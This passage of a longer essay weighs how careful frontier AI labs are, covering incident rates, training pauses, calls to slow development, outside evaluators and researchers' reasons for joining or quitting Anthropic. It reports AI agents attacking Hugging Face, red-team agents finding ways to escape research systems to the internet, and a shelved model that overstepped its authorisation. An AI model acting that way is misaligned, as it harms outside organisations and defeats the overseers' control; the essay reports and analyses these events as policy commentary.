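### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, while Anthropic has disclosed four breaches. It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI is 25 times as careless. A warned organisation may not have suffered a breach, so the two figures don't count the same thing. Even if they did, the number of incidents a lab reports depends on several things besides its care:

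reported incidents = *E* × *r* × *d* × *s*

Here *E* is the lab's exposure, the number of times it runs agents that could reach an outside system. *r* is the chance that a run goes wrong, *d* is the share of incidents the lab detects, and *s* is the share of detected incidents it discloses.

Suppose one lab runs its agents a million times and 20 runs go wrong. It detects 80% of these and reports all 16. Another lab runs its agents 100,000 times and 10 runs go wrong, but it detects only 30% of these and reports all three. The first lab has reported more than five times as many incidents, yet each run at the second lab is five times as likely to go wrong (100 failures per million runs, compared with 20). These numbers are invented because the labs have not published comparable figures for exposure or detection.

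Dividing the reported incidents by the number of runs would help, but it wouldn't correct for differences in detection. The first lab would have 16 reported incidents per million runs and the second 30, which makes the second look less than twice as bad. To correct for detection, an evaluator could stage harmless incidents at each lab and count how many its monitors caught.

The raw counts that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in August need the same caution. An attack by 700 agents might count as one incident or as 700, and a lab that starts looking harder for incidents will report more of them. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July, so its large number of warnings partly reflects an effort that critics would want every lab to make.

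Differences in exposure only partly excuse the labs, though. A company with the most capable agents has more chances to cause this kind of harm, and a safety-focused lab chooses to be at the frontier because it accepts premise 4. Such a lab might have fewer incidents per run than its rivals, and be more careful in that sense, while its agents still broke into organisations that would have been safe without it. Those organisations have reason to care about the total number of incidents, even though people choosing between two developers should care about the rate.

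### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Since July, the labs have also held back some of their work, which is evidence of care that doesn't depend on how much they disclose about their incidents.

| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking |
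| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Weaknesses in its alignment and security work |
| Meta, by September | The launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
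| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next generation of models, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company says tightening its research security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for the large run.

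OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work but was also short. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several ways to reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before restarting on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it did not tell the public about the restart until 23 October, three weeks later.

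OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. A company that cared only about beating Anthropic would have been tempted to release it anyway. Meta also delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

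*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's August measures. The company has delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This delay is the longest on the list and the only one that the company says was not prompted by an incident or specific concern. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. More than 100 staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, are moving to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved.

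Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since a new leader on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed in front for only about seven weeks. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

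Anthropic has also been speeding up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is a real concession in a close race, but at that pace, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in 2025 even if it lost six full weeks of the year (2 × 46 ÷ 52).

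It is also unclear how much the delay will cost Anthropic, which had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. They may have risen for other reasons, and the company could still lose customers if a rival gets ahead, but investors do not seem to have reacted badly to its caution.

Within about three months, OpenAI stopped training twice and gave up a release. These pauses make it harder to argue that Anthropic's rivals would continue whatever happened. They are good news about AI, but they weaken Anthropic's case for existing, because the more careful OpenAI is, the less the world gains when Anthropic takes its place. Anthropic can answer that its own example helped make OpenAI more careful, and the responses to Amodei's September essay are some evidence of this.

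### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September for two main reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad goals could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if the attack had been its own.

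His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators with employee-like access check whether each company keeps to its safety practices, and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

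The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It does not slow a lab down much, but it could make a slowdown possible, because evaluators could assure each of two reluctant labs that the other had stopped.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show real deception and attacks, so he expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is convincing about research on the models themselves but, like Karnofsky's similar one, it leaves out the time governments needed to write laws.

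Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about Amodei's main worries, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not in public use and a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

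The labs have carried out the first step unevenly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal.

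These are fairly strong terms, though they took some negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's terms for other evaluators are weaker. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab.

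OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It presented them as a way to meet the White House accord that leading labs signed in September, which called for independent outside auditors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks well of the organisations OpenAI chose but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

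This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's "Race to the Top". OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's promise within a day and partly carried it out within about two months. In the earlier model's terms, Anthropic probably increased *b*, the risk that other developers remove by copying it. But OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise more fully than it copied Anthropic's practice. It also had other reasons to accept outside scrutiny, since METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack.

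When Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. Other companies may be less willing to copy a slowdown than to copy letting evaluators in, because slowing down would lose them time in the race.

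### Motive, exposure and publicity

Critics have other explanations for Anthropic's conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. A leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

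The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was more dismissive in June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for a global agreement.

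OpenAI's motives are just as hard to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced its August changes when outsiders were already paying close attention to the labs' failures. After a public attack, even executives with no interest in safety might have stopped training for two weeks to protect the company from lawsuits and regulation.

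Premise 3 is about conduct, and a precaution protects people equally well whether a company takes it for fear of bad publicity or out of concern for them. But motives help to predict what a lab will do when nobody is watching or when caution becomes expensive. Anyone who makes the "better us than them" argument is asking the public to trust the lab in those situations too. If a rival would be equally careful under the same scrutiny, governments could get the benefit by scrutinising the rival, without needing another lab.

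To separate the effects of motive and exposure, evaluators would need to compare labs whose agents were doing similar work with similar access to outside systems, and test how well each lab detected incidents. If Anthropic's agents still caused fewer incidents per run, the difference would be due to its methods. That would be strong evidence for premise 3, but it would not prove good motives, since a lab could also get better methods by hiring better engineers.

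Publicity is easier to rule out as a motive when a lab takes a precaution that hurts its business and doesn't announce it. Evaluators with access to internal records could find decisions to delay a training run or reject a profitable use, and see what reasons staff gave at the time. They could also look for cases where the lab chose not to be careful, such as denying a safety team's request for more time. Their evidence would be most useful if they examined several labs in the same way and published their findings even when a lab disliked them.

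It would also help to know whether a lab supports the same rules when it is behind as when it is ahead. Anthropic called for testing and auditing in 2023, before it led the field, which is some evidence against Karpf's criticism. But neither its place in the race nor a fixed conviction clearly explains its later changes of position.

January offers a more direct test. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough, but Anthropic itself will decide whether it is. METR's staff could say publicly whether they agree. If they thought the work was unfinished, and Anthropic kept waiting while OpenAI or Google overtook it, exposure and publicity would not explain its restraint well.

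## The researcher who takes the job

A researcher with a job offer from Anthropic has to decide on the evidence available now, while outsiders can wait until January to see how the company behaves. Joe Carlsmith was in that position in November 2025, and *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* explains why he was joining a company that he thought might help destroy humanity.

### Carlsmith's decision

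Carlsmith had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the written guidance on how it should behave.

He puts a "double-digit" probability on the technology destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic, his new employer, will cause human extinction or a complete loss of human control, or play an important part in either, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person.

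He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and he sums it up as getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean people can control such systems without first making large scientific advances. Otherwise, less capable AIs would have to make those advances very quickly. Their work might be faulty in ways people couldn't detect, some of them might be working against their developers, and nobody could learn from a fatal mistake. Thinking the plan through made him more pessimistic.

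He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify building it. He thinks even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The only viable justification left is that someone else might build it. In a wiser world, he writes, no company would be allowed to try with today's knowledge. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone, or that everyone worried about AI should avoid working there.

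He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and that the chance was good enough to be worth testing. His background suited the work on Claude's character. He had also written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to see how companies develop it. He acknowledges the objection that the most dangerous AIs will probably be ones that disobey their guidance, so improving the guidance may not help much. He gives this some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written guidance.

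He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that anyone imagining this should also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This qualification is serious because he also worries that the company is taking too much of the talent in AI safety. Without Anthropic, some of those people might be making its rivals more careful or working for governments. He accepts that he adds to the problem by joining.

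### Good work for a harmful employer

Carlsmith argues that a job can be right even if the employer does net harm, provided that this particular person's work there does good, so he doesn't base his decision to join Anthropic on the company being good for the world. He starts by assuming that a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, which means someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But her own work can do enough good to outweigh that harm.

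Suppose a company does 1,000 units of net harm, and a typical employee makes it 0.1% more effective at everything it does. A safety researcher who contributes that much adds one unit of harm. If her research does three units of good, she does two units of good overall, though the company is still harmful. But if the research does only a quarter of the good she expects, she does a quarter of a unit of harm overall. The figures are invented, but they show why Carlsmith says people have to judge each case separately and adjust for their biases.

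Even when the sum comes out positive, he asks whether taking the job is permissible and whether it fits the policy one would want people who reason similarly to follow. He does not try to settle either question. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work where they do, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic.

George's case shows how much depends on that intuition. The same weighing of consequences implies that he should take the job, but Williams thought he should refuse. To reach a different conclusion about the safety researcher, Carlsmith needs a difference between her and George that doesn't come from weighing the consequences of their choices.

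One difference between George and a safety researcher is their daily work. George would be making weapons, which goes against his convictions, and he would help only by making fewer of them than someone else would. A safety researcher tries to stop AI from doing harm. She might want to do that even if nobody were racing to build it, so her job can express her convictions.

Carlsmith's own job seems to fall between these. He has written for years about what values AI systems should have, so the work continues a project of his. But Claude's character is also part of what customers pay for, and he believes no company should be building superintelligence yet. That belief brings him closer to George than a founder who objects only to the pace would be.

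Carlsmith differs from George in how easily someone could replace him. The older chemist's argument would fail if George were uniquely gifted at weapons research, whereas Carlsmith wants his job partly because he thinks he is unusually well suited to it. If he's right, neither the good he does there nor whatever help he gives the company in its race would have happened without him.

### Burnout, failure and corruption

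A job that is right at the start may not stay right. MacAskill discusses burnout, failure and corruption as objections to his view that people should often take lucrative jobs and give the money away. Each objection applies to AI researchers in a different way.

Someone who hates her job may become so miserable that she has to leave, and MacAskill expects this to happen most to people who feel the job violates their integrity. An animal rights activist might be unable to go on working in an abattoir even if she believed it was the best thing she could do. He suggests finding a community of like-minded people, or spending holidays visiting the projects one's donations pay for. A safety researcher at a lab has plenty of like-minded colleagues, but she has no project to visit, because her success would be a disaster that didn't happen. If she stops finding the job painful, it may be because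 she has got used to something she was right to mind.

MacAskill uses "failure" to mean not getting or keeping the lucrative job. Employers may want a ruthlessness that altruistic people lack, and if so, he recommends careers such as private medicine or flying aircraft. An AI researcher can also fail while keeping her job, if the company listens to her only when following her advice requires little sacrifice. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly failed in this way when it asked for chips.

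Corruption, the gradual adoption of colleagues' values, is the hardest of these to guard against. The binding deed that MacAskill suggests for philanthropists works because anyone can check whether they have paid. A researcher cannot sign a deed to stay as worried about AI as she was when she joined, and she shouldn't want to, because she may learn something that should reassure her. A trial period of a year or two has a similar weakness, because by the time she judges whether it went well, her colleagues may already have changed her values.

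MacAskill replies that these dangers reflect some people's weakness of will and don't make the career itself wrong. That is a reasonable reply to people who think charity work is morally better in itself. But a careful person's main reason for joining a lab is that she will stay careful, so a predictable chance that she won't is a reason not to join.

### Shares in the company

A commenter asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity, which started a long exchange. An Anthropic employee replied that holding shares hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about the value of their shares when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They thought that friends, a secure high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings biased them far more. They guessed that even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had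 at least ten times as much influence as equity on how a person thinks about these questions.

Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never having thought about the money is weak evidence that it had no influence. The employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, but admitted that this leaves a bias, because donors want their donations to be large. Many colleagues plan to support similar causes, so an altruistic employee may want the company to succeed for the sake of everyone's donations, not just their own.

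One participant thought that an employee who calls for caution might persuade colleagues more easily if she holds equity, because she stands to lose money along with them. The same participant thought it better to have no stake when speaking to the public, because many people already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would largely remove it. He noted that a salary can also bias people if they fear losing it by annoying someone. He still planned to accept the shares for now. His reasons included donations, but also security, freedom in his later career, helping his family and perhaps having children, and he said openly that he gives weight to non-altruistic reasons. He might give up the shares if his role or his understanding changed.

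The decision gets harder the longer it is postponed. If the company does well, the shares will be worth more each year, and their owner may have made plans that depend on them. Carlsmith tries to limit this by arranging his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and see the shares lose value.

He also raised the possibility of labs paying all staff, or only those working on safety, in cash instead of shares. If the cash were worth as much as the shares, a safety researcher would lose her stake in the company's success without losing income. Expecting safety staff to refuse equity would mean a large pay cut for them, and might push researchers who care about both safety and money into making models more capable. But only the company can change how it pays people, so for now an employee who wants to avoid the conflict has to accept the pay cut.

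### What employees can say

Carlsmith settled what he could say in public before he joined. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated on his writing plans. He still expects social pressure and being busy to make it somewhat harder to write what he wants, and if he became unable to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. Most new employees probably have less power to negotiate such terms.

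Some people leave so that they can speak freely about the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 for this reason, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But people who leave are not always free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have existed. The company then released former employees from most of these agreements.

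Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements of its own. Carlsmith thinks this was bad, though he notes that the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. The secrecy made them worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed an agreement.

Ordinary confidentiality rules can also keep relevant evidence from the public. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he would like to share two internal documents, one about planning for high-risk situations and one about transparency and accountability inside the company. His agreements did not allow it. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, mentions a report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. An OpenAI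 executive told New York City lawmakers that she did not know whether that was the reason, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns.

New York City's council is considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The bill could help an employee who sees her company break a rule, but it would do little for one who thinks the company is acting legally and still endangering everybody.

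### What colleagues believe

Carlsmith worries that working at a lab could change his views directly, since people tend to absorb the beliefs of those around them. He had already published many of his core views on AI, so he and his readers can compare his later opinions with them. He also plans to keep talking to people who see things differently. He does not promise to resist every change towards his colleagues' opinions, because some of those opinions may be right.

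The belief that rivals are less careful needs particular attention, because an employee's reason for working at a lab may depend on it and she usually can't check it. Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. A commenter on Carlsmith's post pointed out that people who oppose the labs have like-minded friends too, but expected more precautions from people building something so dangerous.

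### Deciding in advance when to leave

An employee who expects her judgement to drift can decide in advance what would make her resign. Carlsmith has done some of this. Besides his condition about public writing, he says that if he comes to think working at Anthropic is a mistake, he hopes he will simply admit it and leave. He thinks he is more likely to leave because he finds better work elsewhere than because of the ethics of developing AI.

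A researcher's promise to leave if she concludes that the job is a mistake offers little protection against corruption, because it depends on her judgement, which may have changed. A more useful condition would be one that other people can observe. For example, she might have resolved in 2025 to resign if Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. In February 2026 she would have known the condition had been met. But by then she might also have found the company's explanation convincing and decided that her resolution had been naive.

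She could give a friend outside the industry a copy of the resolution and ask the friend to hold her to it, or at least to make her explain what she had learned since. That would make it embarrassing to forget, but no one can foresee every reason for leaving. A rigid condition might also make her resign just when she could do the most good by staying. So when a condition is met, it seems better for her to decide again, with people who don't work at the company, than to resign automatically.

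### Staying, protesting and leaving

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Sutskever's announcement contained no such criticism, and he said he was confident the company would build AGI safely, although news reports often describe both men as having left over safety. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he was still willing to work at an AI lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

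Mrinank Sharma's reasons in *Why I Left Anthropic* sound more like Williams's. He writes that he achieved what he wanted at the company, where he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. But he had also "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and at Anthropic, where he says people constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. He wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity", and he hoped to write and perhaps study poetry.

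Williams thought a person should be able to explain a refusal without mentioning his integrity. Sharma can do this by pointing to the pressures he describes and the questions he wants to explore. He does not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong, and he praises his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions. He explains in the letter why he had to leave, but gives little guidance on whether anyone else should.

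Coxon meant his reasons for resigning in September 2026 to apply to others. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, which makes models more capable. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible. His comparison, based on working at both companies, partly supports Anthropic's claim to be different, but he didn't think the difference was enough.

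He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he gave up a lot of money. His warnings could also reduce the value of the OpenAI equity he still holds.

Coxon had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". This directly challenges Carlsmith's argument that a person's own work can be good enough to justify helping a harmful employer, because Coxon felt that safety work would still implicate him in what the company did. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity is compatible with both views, because a safety researcher can be complicit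 to a small degree and still be justified.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals are racing them.

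In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport says he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. They are strange things for employees to say about their employer, but Hubinger and Marks were being open about what they believed, which is part of integrity on Calhoun's account. Their support also made Coxon's claims harder to dismiss. It suggests that Anthropic's senior researchers can be very frank in public, although Hubinger and Marks were not asking the company to close.

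In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. By September there were more than 1,300, according to Nolan. The tools they asked for are roughly what two labs reluctant to race need in an assurance game.

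The letter is good evidence that many people inside rival labs would like to go slower, which Karnofsky had doubted was true of most developers. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up to do so. Because such senior people signed, an ordinary employee probably risked little by adding her name, and she could go back to the same work the next day. OpenAI's chief scientist signed in July, and on 28 August the company started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

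Coxon's post had far more effect on the public than any earlier resignation. It had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and later that week the heads of rival labs agreed on the need to slow down. The post may have contributed to that, but so did the attack on Hugging Face and the July letter, and nobody can separate their effects.

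Lichtenberg attributes the difference in reach mostly to timing, since by September most Americans already disliked the rapid building of data centres. He also cites research on how beliefs can spread through repetition, whether or not they are true. The number of views therefore doesn't show that Coxon had a better argument than Sharma or Leike. The response surprised Coxon himself, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Another researcher who resigns hoping for a similar response will probably be disappointed, so anyone who leaves needs a reason that would still be good if few people noticed.

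In October Coxon told New York's city council that the industry needed "some kind of slowdown". He had addressed his farewell post to the researchers still at the labs, asking whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.
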